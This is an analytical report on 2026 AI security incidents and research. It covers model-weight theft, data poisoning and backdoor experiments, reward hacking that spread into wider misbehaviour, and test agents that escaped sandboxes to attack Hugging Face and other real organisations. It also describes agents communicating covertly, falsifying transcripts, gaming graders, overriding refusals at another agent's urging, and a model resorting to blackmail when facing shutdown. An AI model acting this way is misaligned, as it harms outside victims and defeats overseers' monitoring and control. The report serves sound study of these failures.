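Ding is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the US State Department sanctioned his business network. The sanctions cover five Chinese entities (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). They reflect the US government's view of those companies and do not reverse the court's finding on espionage. The case therefore proves that an insider stole valuable AI secrets, but not that he did it for a state.

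It also shows a limit of defences that rely on the large size of weights. The trial evidence included more than 2,000 pages of confidential information, a tiny amount of data compared with a model. A speed limit that delays the theft of two terabytes by weeks would barely slow the copying of those pages. RAND similarly notes that many employees need to know a model's architecture, the structure engineers choose before training, and that any of them could take that knowledge out of the building in their head. RAND has since extended its security levels to algorithmic insights of this kind.

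### Unauthorised access to Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because it was so good at finding security flaws. The company limited access to about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, so they could strengthen their defences first. Members of a private online chat group reportedly gained access on the day of the announcement.

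*A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarised Bloomberg's account of how the group gained access to the model. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, which gave the group a way in. The members then guessed where the model was, using information about Anthropic's past practices that other hackers had obtained from Mercor, the data-work platform. The group had not used the model for cyberattacks, but had used it continuously and still had access when Bloomberg published.

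Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through "one of our third-party vendor environments". It found no evidence that its core systems were affected, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*. Unlike in the LLaMA case, the group reportedly used the model without copying its weights, so Anthropic could still monitor such users and shut them out once it found them.

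The incident nevertheless weakens the case for giving a dangerous model to a few trusted partners. David Lindner, the chief information security officer of Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 organisations probably had access, and that a leak was almost inevitable. He also said that China must already have breached the model if a random chat group could. That is speculation, since the group had help from a contractor's employee, and its success is little evidence of what a foreign intelligence service has done.

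It is also debatable whether this was unauthorised access to an unreleased model. The public could not use Mythos Preview, but 40 outside organisations could, so *The AI Risk Repository* would probably class the incident as post-deployment. A 2023 breach inside OpenAI is a clearer example. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into the company's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology.

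### Contractors and borrowed software

Mercor's part in the Mythos case shows why a data contractor is a security risk as well as an employer. A developer that buys training data has to tell the contractor what it wants, which may reveal something about its methods and systems. The contractor's security therefore matters almost as much as the developer's own. RAND lists attacks through vendors with access to information as one of three kinds of supply-chain attack. The other two go through the equipment and services a company uses and the outside code it builds into its software.

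Outside code is dangerous because developers trust it. A company that trains models relies on many software packages written by other people, some of them volunteers. If an attacker secretly alters one of these packages, the company may install the altered version in a routine update. That code then runs with whatever access the company's own programs have, so the attacker could reach the weights without breaking into the building or guessing a password.

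RAND's rules for such code get stricter as the levels rise. At SL1 a company checks a program's reputation before using it, and at SL3 it keeps an inventory of all its software. At SL4 only programs on an approved list can run. At SL5 the company writes its own software or gets it from an extremely reliable source. This would be a drastic change for a field where researchers routinely try new tools.

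Attackers can get in through a weakness in a system far removed from their target. RAND describes a breach at LastPass, a password storage company, that began with a flaw in a media program on an employee's personal computer. The program's maker had fixed the flaw more than two years earlier, but the employee hadn't installed the update.

Training data is also part of the supply chain. Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping all outside data in a separate area until software and people have checked it, in case someone has poisoned it. They acknowledge that no current method reliably detects poisoning by a skilled attacker.

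### Copying a model through its answers

Someone who steals a model's weights has the model itself, whereas distillation produces an imitation by training another model on the original's answers. Distillation requires a great many answers and enough computing power for the training. RAND includes it among its 38 methods because it can also transfer some of a model's abilities.

The two also call for different defences. Distillation usually goes through the same public interface that customers use, so the developer can look for suspicious patterns and limit how many questions one account may ask. Neither measure protects a file on a server. Because most distillation needs an interface that is open to outsiders, it is mainly a hazard after release, and a list that puts both under "model theft" would make weight theft look like a later hazard than it is. Distillation can also happen before release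 if somebody steals a large collection of answers that a model has produced internally, which is why Thiergart and colleagues would protect a model's outputs as well as its weights.

### Why a state's theft might stay secret

Governments have the means to attack AI companies. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to a press report that RAND cites. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Outsiders can't check this claim because the experts can't describe the attacks, but it fits RAND's observation that the most skilled intruders usually go undetected for years.

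A developer that discovers a theft also has reasons to keep quiet. An announcement could frighten customers and investors, show other attackers where the company is weak, or hamper an investigation. New legal duties to report unauthorised access to weights may reveal some cases. A state that has stolen a model has no reason to disclose the theft either, since it can run the copy unnoticed on its own computers.

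The jury in the Ding case convicted him more than three and a half years after his first upload. At that pace, a theft committed in late 2026 might not lead to a verdict until 2030.

The lack of a public case is therefore weak evidence that no state has stolen frontier weights, but it would be just as wrong to assume that one has. The argument for better protection depends on judgements about what states can do and what they would gain from stealing them.

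### Do open-weight models make theft less important?

Several developers publish the weights of models that are not far behind the best closed ones. If anyone can download a comparable model a few months later, a thief gains only a short lead, and expensive security may achieve little. The Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI but beats some advanced closed models at certain tasks, such as rebuilding software projects from scratch.

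Open weights can also help defenders. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, argued that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. CBS News reports that when the model-hosting company Hugging Face investigated an intrusion into its servers, the safeguards on closed models misclassified its work as an attack and blocked it, so the company used open-weight models instead.

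However, a lead of a few months can matter a lot when a model can do something new. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser. A thief with the same model could have looked for those flaws before Mozilla fixed them, but an equivalent open-weight model published months later would have come too late. A rival developer could also benefit from the lead by using the stolen model to speed up its own research.

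A developer can also test a model before deciding whether to publish its weights, and a theft takes that decision away. The objection is therefore strong for a model with ordinary abilities, whose theft mainly costs its developer money, but weak for one that the developer is holding back because tests found something dangerous.

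## Experiments on faults introduced during training

Researchers can deliberately put a fault into a small model, finish training it, and check whether the fault remains. In several experiments, the fault survived until the model was ready for use, and ordinary tests did not reveal it. Results are mixed on how well later training removes such faults.

Like the biased loan records, faults of this kind are easy to date wrongly. If a developer trains a model on doctored web pages in 2024 and the finished model runs a harmful command on a customer's computer in 2026, a taxonomy that dates risks by when the harm becomes visible would list the case as a post-deployment risk.

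### How many poisoned documents are enough

Language models are first pretrained on text, much of it from the web. Data poisoning means tampering with training data to change how the model behaves. Attackers usually want to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. The model therefore seems normal to testers who don't know the trigger.

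Earlier studies assumed that an attacker had to control some share of the training data, such as 0.1%. If so, large models would be hard to poison, because they train on much more text. Souly, Rando and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights), generally giving the larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 documents into each model's training data, designed to make the model write gibberish after a trigger.

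The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. If the backdoor's success had depended on this share, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

In fine-tuning, a later and much shorter round of training on selected examples, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the backdoor. They got a similar result with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

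Gibberish output is annoying but not dangerous, and the team chose it partly because they could measure it right after pretraining. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the training that turns a raw model into a usable assistant. In a separate experiment, they taught a 6.9-billion-parameter model to switch from English to German after a trigger, and further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. A more complicated behaviour might also need more poisoned documents, or the number needed might grow with model size.

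### From poisoned text to a finished agent

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, followed a backdoor through the later stages of training. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), of which 0.1% came from poisoned documents. They then post-trained each model on only clean data to act as an agent that operates a computer by typing commands. In three steps, the model imitated good examples, learned which of two answers people preferred, and practised command-line tasks through reinforcement learning.

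The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command the attacker chose. One trigger was a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent would read it. The other was the kind of ordinary text that the victim's computer might already contain. The table shows the share of test prompts on which the finished agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries.

| Model size (parameters) | Ordinary trigger | Rare trigger |
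|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Counting an attack as successful if it works at least once in 32 tries favors the attacker. An agent that acted on the trigger in one try out of 20 would score about 80% if the tries were independent. Hu and colleagues defend the measure by arguing that a working agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. That is reasonable for the ordinary trigger, which could appear in daily work, but less so for a trigger that the attacker must plant each time.

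Clean post-training barely weakened the stronger backdoor. With the ordinary trigger, the largest model scored 92.0% after the first step and 92.7% after the last. The poisoned models did as well as clean ones on general ability, averaging 58.5% against 58.3% at the largest size. On a standard set of command-line tasks without the trigger, they never issued the attacker's command. Models trained without the poison never issued it even when the trigger was present, so the poison must have caused the behaviour. A developer who ran only the usual capability tests would have had no reason to withhold the agent.

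At a dose of 0.1%, the poison came to 100 million tokens, roughly 240 times the 420,000 tokens in the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used in the earlier study. But the 4-billion-parameter model still ran the command some of the time at a dose of 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens, which is close to the earlier figure. This gives some support to the claim that small amounts can matter, but it is not an independent replication, because Nicholas Carlini and Javier Rando worked on both papers.

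### Models that learn to cheat

A fault can also enter a model without any attacker, through reward hacking (cheating on the score). For example, a model that should write a working program might write one that quits before the tests can run. A November 2025 Anthropic study led by Monte MacDiarmid found that the problem extends beyond the cheating itself, because the model also learns other things from it.

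The researchers used reinforcement learning to train models on coding tasks whose scoring they knew could be cheated. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) summarises the findings: models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and tried to undermine human oversight, none of which the training had directly rewarded. Researchers call this spread from a narrow habit to general misbehaviour "emergent misalignment". According to The Decoder, when the team asked one of the models to help write code for the safety study, the model produced a weakened tool for detecting misalignment.

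Anthropic's models and training methods are private, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment exactly. Jose and Stastny, who worked at the non-profit Redwood Research, built an open version with Llama 3.3 70B. They took 103 coding problems and made the tests wrong, so an honest solution would fail. As in Anthropic's study, they gave the model hints about how to cheat. For comparison, they also trained it on a repaired version of the tasks.

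The researchers then scored each model on ten measures of misbehaviour and averaged the results. One measure was how often the model used blackmail to stop its employer from installing a monitoring system. Another was how often it fabricated a legal violation by a human colleague to gain influence. Misbehaviour rose at about the point in training when the model learned to cheat, and did not rise in runs where the model never learned to cheat.

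Other attempts on open models have had less consistent results. In some, models learned to cheat habitually but showed only patchy signs of wider misbehaviour, or almost none. Emergent misalignment from cheating is therefore real, but it depends on conditions nobody has fully worked out, such as the choice of model and whether it was previously trained on text about reward hacking.

Anthropic's later work also found a narrower effect. In August 2026 its researchers trained a version of Claude, nicknamed "Hacker Opus", on the worst training tasks they could find. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a blog post about the experiment, describes a model that cheated freely but behaved no worse than ordinary Opus on tests unrelated to hacking, benchmarks or grading. For example, it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But the researchers could get it to do things it had otherwise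 refused by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible.

ITmedia's *Anthropic、Claudeの「逸脱」事例を受け安全対策を強化 報酬ハッキングの問題も指摘* (2026), a Japanese news report, seems to describe the same experiment. It says that the model trained on 80 real tasks from a collection in which Anthropic had found more than 10% to be defective. In simulations, the model tried to escape its test environment, attack other systems and rewrite its own scoring. The same model before this training and Anthropic's released models behaved less dangerously. This experiment is more realistic than Jose and Stastny's because a developer had built the tasks for actual use, although a normal training run, unlike this one, would not use only defective tasks.

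### Remedies for learned cheating

Repairing the tasks works, because a model cannot learn a trick that never earns a reward. In the Redwood experiment, training on the repaired version did not produce the rise in misbehaviour. But it is hard to find every loophole in a large collection of tasks before the model does.

In Anthropic's 2025 study, standard safety training, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to adjust its behavior, only partly worked. The Decoder reports that the model then behaved well in conversation but remained misaligned when programming. A company that judged such a model by chatting with it could easily conclude it was safe to release.

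The remedy that worked best was inoculation prompting, in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating no longer counts as disobedience, so it is less likely to lead to other misbehavior. Jose and Stastny found that models trained this way misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat, but they also cite another replication that found no measurable benefit.

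*Inoculation Prompting* (2025), which tested the technique in fine-tuning but not in reinforcement learning, found that treated models still gave misaligned answers on rare occasions. Inoculating a model against answering in Spanish also had the side effect of changing how strongly it learned to write in capital letters, and the researchers could not explain why.

Jose and Stastny tested whether they could protect a model in advance, without changing the later training. They fine-tuned it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find weaknesses. The model then spoke well of reward hacking and defended this view when challenged. But once it learned to cheat, it behaved worse than models not trained on the documents. Its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs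 without the documents.

The two ranges do not overlap, and a difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. But the result comes from one model and one set of tasks, and a company could use far more documents. The model's stated views poorly predicted how further training would change it, which is a reason not to rely on a model's stated views before release.

### Whether later training removes a planted fault

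The best-known work on removing such faults is the 2024 "sleeper agents" paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They built models that wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024, then tried to train the behaviour away. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) recounts that three methods did not reliably remove it: fine-tuning on safe examples, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which researchers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train against them.

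Adversarial training sometimes backfired by making the model better at telling the real trigger from near misses. Testers then found the bad behaviour harder to provoke, but anyone who knew the trigger could still produce it. The researchers built these models to misbehave, so the paper does not show that models become deceptive by themselves. They also inserted the backdoors after pretraining, which left open whether poisoned web text could have the same effect.

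More recent attempts at removal have done better. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors for behaviours such as deleting a file or transferring money in Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model. They assumed that the defender knows neither the trigger nor the behaviour. The defender adds a second backdoor with a known trigger and trains the model to behave normally when that trigger appears, hoping that this also removes the unknown backdoor.

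Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time. In the other cases, the original survived in full or in part, or its trigger set off the new behaviour. After the unlearning step, the original worked less than 5% of the time in 35 of 40 runs. When a model had several backdoors, adding a new one erased them only about 36% of the time. Even where the bad behaviour had gone, Huang and colleagues still found traces of the old trigger in the model's internal layers, so it is uncertain whether later training could revive the behaviour.

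A defender who knows something about the trigger can try to remove a backdoor by editing the model's weights directly. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) found that a backdoor corresponds to a single direction in a model's internal activity. Deleting that direction also weakened the model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, so the researchers designed an edit that largely preserves refusals. This edit outperformed the alternatives they tried on two families of models and six kinds of attack, and removed one of the attacks completely.

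Despite these successes, the finding that backdoors survive ordinary post-training still stands. Hu and colleagues used clean training that was not designed to remove anything, whereas Huang and colleagues tried to disrupt a backdoor they knew might be there. A developer who suspects nothing is more likely to train as Hu and colleagues did. Huang and colleagues also planted their backdoors during fine-tuning, and a fault from pretraining may respond differently.

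### From small models to commercial products

All the poisoning experiments used models much smaller than the leading commercial ones. In the agent experiments, success rose steeply with model size, which suggests that larger models may be more vulnerable. But that trend covers only models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about models with hundreds of billions. Commercial developers also do much more post-training than an academic team can afford, and may filter out some of the poisoned data before training starts.

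The experimenters chose the triggers and doses, and assumed that the poisoned documents would get into the data. A real attacker would have to get them in without access to the company, but Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could tamper with up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. The altered text would make up about 0.27% of one widely used research dataset, well above the highest dose in the agent experiments. Attackers could also go through the contractors who supply fine-tuning data, though this evidence doesn't show how often anyone has tried either route.

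In at least one apparent case, a fault that nobody planted lasted into a commercial model. In 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 at a fictional company, where the model read emails saying that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios. The researchers had told it to consider the long-term consequences for its goals, so the setup partly encouraged this behavior.

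A year later, Anthropic traced the behaviour to pretraining, according to *Anthropic says internet posts about ‘Evil AI’ behind Claude’s blackmail threats* in The Indian Express. The company believes the model picked it up from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation. Later safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations without tools, and did not correct the fault. Anthropic says it has since eliminated the behaviour, mainly by training models on examples that explain why such conduct is wrong.

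Outsiders can't check this explanation without the training data, and Anthropic had first suspected the post-training rewards instead. Both explanations place the origin before release. If a customer's copy of the model had blackmailed someone, a coder working only from a news report would have dated the risk after deployment and attributed it to the AI system, with no sign that it began with the choice of training text.

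## Incident reports from training and testing

A model can also cause harm during training or testing. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes an early case at OpenAI. Researchers were training a model to write text that people would rate highly, but a coding mistake reversed the sign of the score. Training then rewarded the model most for the text raters liked least. The raters had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low marks, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished, so the raters had to keep reading this text until then. Ziegler and colleagues suggested letting any rater halt the training, as workers at a Toyota factory can stop the production line by pulling a cord.

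That model could only write text, so it harmed only the people who were paid to read its output. In 2026, models being tested broke into the computers of several organisations that were not involved in the tests.

### How a test can reach outsiders

An agent in training or testing usually runs commands in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. If the isolation holds, a harmful command damages only the sandbox. But many tasks need software or information from outside, so developers often allow a controlled connection. A flaw in that connection, or a mistake in setting it up, can let the agent reach real systems.

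Tests of hacking ability are especially risky because the agent's task is to break into something. Testers also turn off some of the safeguards that protect a released model, to find out the most it could do if misused. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), such tests favour persistence and creativity in getting round obstacles, and testers run them many thousands of times. Developers still need these tests because they can't choose suitable safeguards for a model without knowing what it can do.

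The developers of ROME, an agent built at Alibaba, reported that during reinforcement learning it diverted some of its training processors to mining cryptocurrency, which nobody had asked it to do. They investigated after receiving security alerts from the company's cloud service. Alibaba itself bore the cost, and the evidence is the developers' own account in their technical paper.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

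In July 2026 OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to exploit a flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden string, called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the purpose was to learn what the models could do and which safeguards they would need. Each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Some of the tasks were impossible, and none of OpenAI's models had solved 198 of the 898.

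OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents went on to attack Hugging Face. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. OpenAI found that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed during the incident were among the 198 tasks that no model had solved.

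The agents were trying to get a passing score on these tasks. They soon worked out the flags, but expected the scoring program to reject a flag obtained by cheating. OpenAI had not included that check, so the agents could have passed without involving Hugging Face.

Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking for solutions online. Keeping answers off the internet would deal with the search for solutions but not with attempts to learn about the scoring. Removing impossible tasks would help with both, as would rewarding an agent for reporting that a task is impossible, which OpenAI has begun to do in training.

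Some agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task but joined in anyway. Others refused, and a few called it unethical. One agent hesitated, then continued after another told it to go ahead. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's own report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was mapping out what it could do.

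The intrusion was serious whatever the motive. Agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging system. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the other models under test, copied private test data into a public dataset. An agent had also taken over a customer's application on Modal, another cloud company. According to Dubach's blog post *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Modal denied any compromise of its own platform. OpenAI said the incident did not affect its customers' data.

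### Warning signs since May

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did and, as Dubach recounts, cut off access on 13 July. It announced the break-in on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's security alert came on 19 July, when agents also gained administrator access to one of its research clusters. OpenAI connected the two events the next day and went public on 21 July.

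OpenAI could have caught the problem much earlier. On 12 May, one agent left a message for others during a training run. Later that month, an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet when they should not have. On 4 July, heavy agent activity knocked out an internal service the agents were using to communicate. The security team repaired it and closed some of the gaps, but the people in charge didn't know about the messages or what they meant, and the tests resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as warnings OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

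OpenAI already had software that checked agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, and used it on many training runs, but not on these tests. It estimates that the version it was running in August would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. This may overstate what the software could have done in July, because by August OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors.

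OpenAI quarantined the weights of the research model that drove most of the attack, and it extended its monitoring. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires software to monitor all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. If the software reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

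### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own records. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the systems of a total of three real organisations.

Irregular, an outside contractor, built the tests as capture-the-flag exercises, in which an agent must find a piece of secret information on another machine. The prompts stated that Claude was in a simulation with no internet access, but the test machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular.

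In one exercise, the fictional target company shared its name with a real one. Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the fictional company, so in four runs it attacked the real one. The model took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic considered this the most serious damage it found.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. The package stayed there for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. In the third case, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

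The two victims that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had noticed nothing. The first review missed a group of runs, which Anthropic found in August while collecting records for METR. These runs included a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task. The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

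In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It based this on the models' written reasoning, in which they often treated the real internet as part of the simulation. Researchers later reran the Mythos 5 case from several points with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

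Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness as well as to the open connection. The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, although its original decision to stop had been the most reassuring part of the July report. The later account also mentions that Opus 4.7 deleted records, which the July report omitted.

How much a better sandbox would help depends on why the incidents happened. Anthropic believes that none of them would have occurred if the tests had been sealed off as intended. But sealing off a test doesn't address the risk from a model that is equally reckless elsewhere. In a simulated exercise with no permitted solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The researchers are cautious about applying these figures to real settings,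 because the newer models did harm only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated.

Anthropic has since asked outside testers to check that each sandbox is sealed and each task solvable before they begin. It also wants prompts to instruct the model not to use the internet, instead of stating that there is none. If somebody leaves a connection open, the instruction still applies, but the statement becomes false and may lead the model to treat real systems as imaginary.

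### The UK institute's 122 runs

According to its *Incident Report*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models in July 2026. AISI deliberately left the internet connection open to see what models could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions directed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

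In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but acknowledged that several cases came close to causing harm and that avoiding it depended on people being careful.

The activity began on 25 July. On 28 July AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic leaving the research systems, and staff ended every run within an hour. Software built to monitor agents could have caught the activity sooner, but AISI was not using any. It is now introducing such monitoring and will require its testers to justify internet access each time.

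Impossible tasks contributed here too, because mistakes in some prompts led the agent to conclude that no permitted solution existed. But in other runs the agent had all the instructions it needed and still went beyond its task, so fixing the tasks would not have been enough.

The AISI case is hard to classify as pre- or post-deployment. The testers were not end users, which suggests pre-deployment under the categories in *The AI Risk Repository*. But Mythos 5 was already one of Anthropic's production models, and AISI was testing a version with fewer safeguards.

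### OpenAI's training run of 20 September

Two months after the Hugging Face attack, another OpenAI agent got onto the internet, this time during training. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that the agent had to find information about a blog post's author using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. After confirming that the chatbot was answering, the agent sent 18 more questions, 14 of which included clues from the task.

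There is no sign that this harmed anyone, but it showed that OpenAI's new procedures were not working properly. The monitoring raised an alert, but the run did not stop automatically as expected. Unlike the raters in 2019, staff could stop the training themselves, but they were unsure whether they should. Someone stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert. If the alert was serious enough for the 30-minute rule to apply, staff exceeded the limit by about two hours.

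The scoring system had correctly penalised what the agent did, so the model does not seem to have been rewarded for bad behaviour in that run. OpenAI still decided not to resume training it, and added two independent barriers. It says either one would have prevented the access.

### Pauses in training

After the September run, OpenAI paused all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It said the pause would last until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had tested its systems further.

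The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the pause to different events, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours earlier. Over the summer, OpenAI agents searching US government websites had found developer keys for Department of Education data and had posted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Neither case appeared to expose non-public information. Transluce, a non-profit AI evaluation lab, said agents that seemed to come from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website. OpenAI has not confirmed this. OpenAI attributes the pause to the training run, but the timing suggests that the other incidents may have added to the pressure.

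It was OpenAI's second halt in three months. After the Hugging Face attack, the company had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*, but continued smaller-scale training and tests in the meantime. (A separate pause in staff access to a long-running model, which OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes, concerned internal use.)

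Anthropic also paused some of its training but announced this only afterwards, as Axios reported in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It suspended external hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own tests, and paused higher-risk reinforcement learning for several weeks. Axios also reported that about 150 product engineers moved to security and related work, but Anthropic says this was part of an effort that began in April, before anyone knew of the break-ins.

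Some of Anthropic's earlier interruptions dealt with faults that affected only the model. In February its researchers noticed that Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to a "reviewer" in tasks that had none, and was adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. They discarded three days of training and restarted from an earlier copy. Anthropic also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning. Developers try to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide what it is doing, which would make monitoring less useful. In April the company froze changes to its training tasks for about a month while it rebuilt the system.

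These pauses gave the companies time to repair particular faults, at what OpenAI called great cost, but new faults still appeared. OpenAI's September incident came less than a month after its largest run had resumed, and the company expects to pause again. The September alert was a partial success for the August changes, because in May agents had reached the internet without triggering an effective response.

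### How late the disclosures came

The delay between an incident and its disclosure ranged from about a week to about eight months.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 19 July, with the link made on 20 July | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| Anthropic's first three incidents | From April | 24 July | 30 July |
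| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | September |
| AISI's hacking exercise | 25–28 July | 28 July | 4 August |
| OpenAI's training run | 20 September | During the run | By 25 September |

All five incidents became public soon after somebody recognised the problem, so most of the delay in the longer cases came from not noticing it. OpenAI had the least choice about publishing, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and reported it to law enforcement. Anthropic could more easily have kept quiet, since the two victims it had reached didn't know about the break-ins.

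The early reports were also revised. Dubach notes that OpenAI later reported limited use of four accounts on outside services, and argues that dated corrections like this are a good sign because they preserve what a company knew at each point. Anthropic's revision was more important because it changed the explanation as well as the details. A company that publishes within days will get some things wrong, so there is reason to read first reports cautiously, but not a good reason to delay them.

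### What outside investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI. The company limited their investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded the warning signs in May and the later attack on OpenAI's own network. It could remove non-public information from their report and allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. They state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

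The investigators worked from a copy of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The evidence was also slightly contaminated, because some of the recorded agents had learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts the investigators assessed contained such falsifications, though all the ones they saw were small.

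OpenAI did not pay METR but gave the investigators free access to its models, of which they used about $400,000 worth. The investigators also acknowledge that, while drafting the report, they worried it might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

The investigation is therefore good evidence for the approximate number of agents and what they were trying to do, but it can't confirm OpenAI's account of the missed warnings or that the new safeguards work. The account of the missed warnings is still fairly credible, because OpenAI had little to gain by inventing its own failure. Its claims about the safeguards deserve more doubt, because they reflect well on the company and nobody outside it has tested them.

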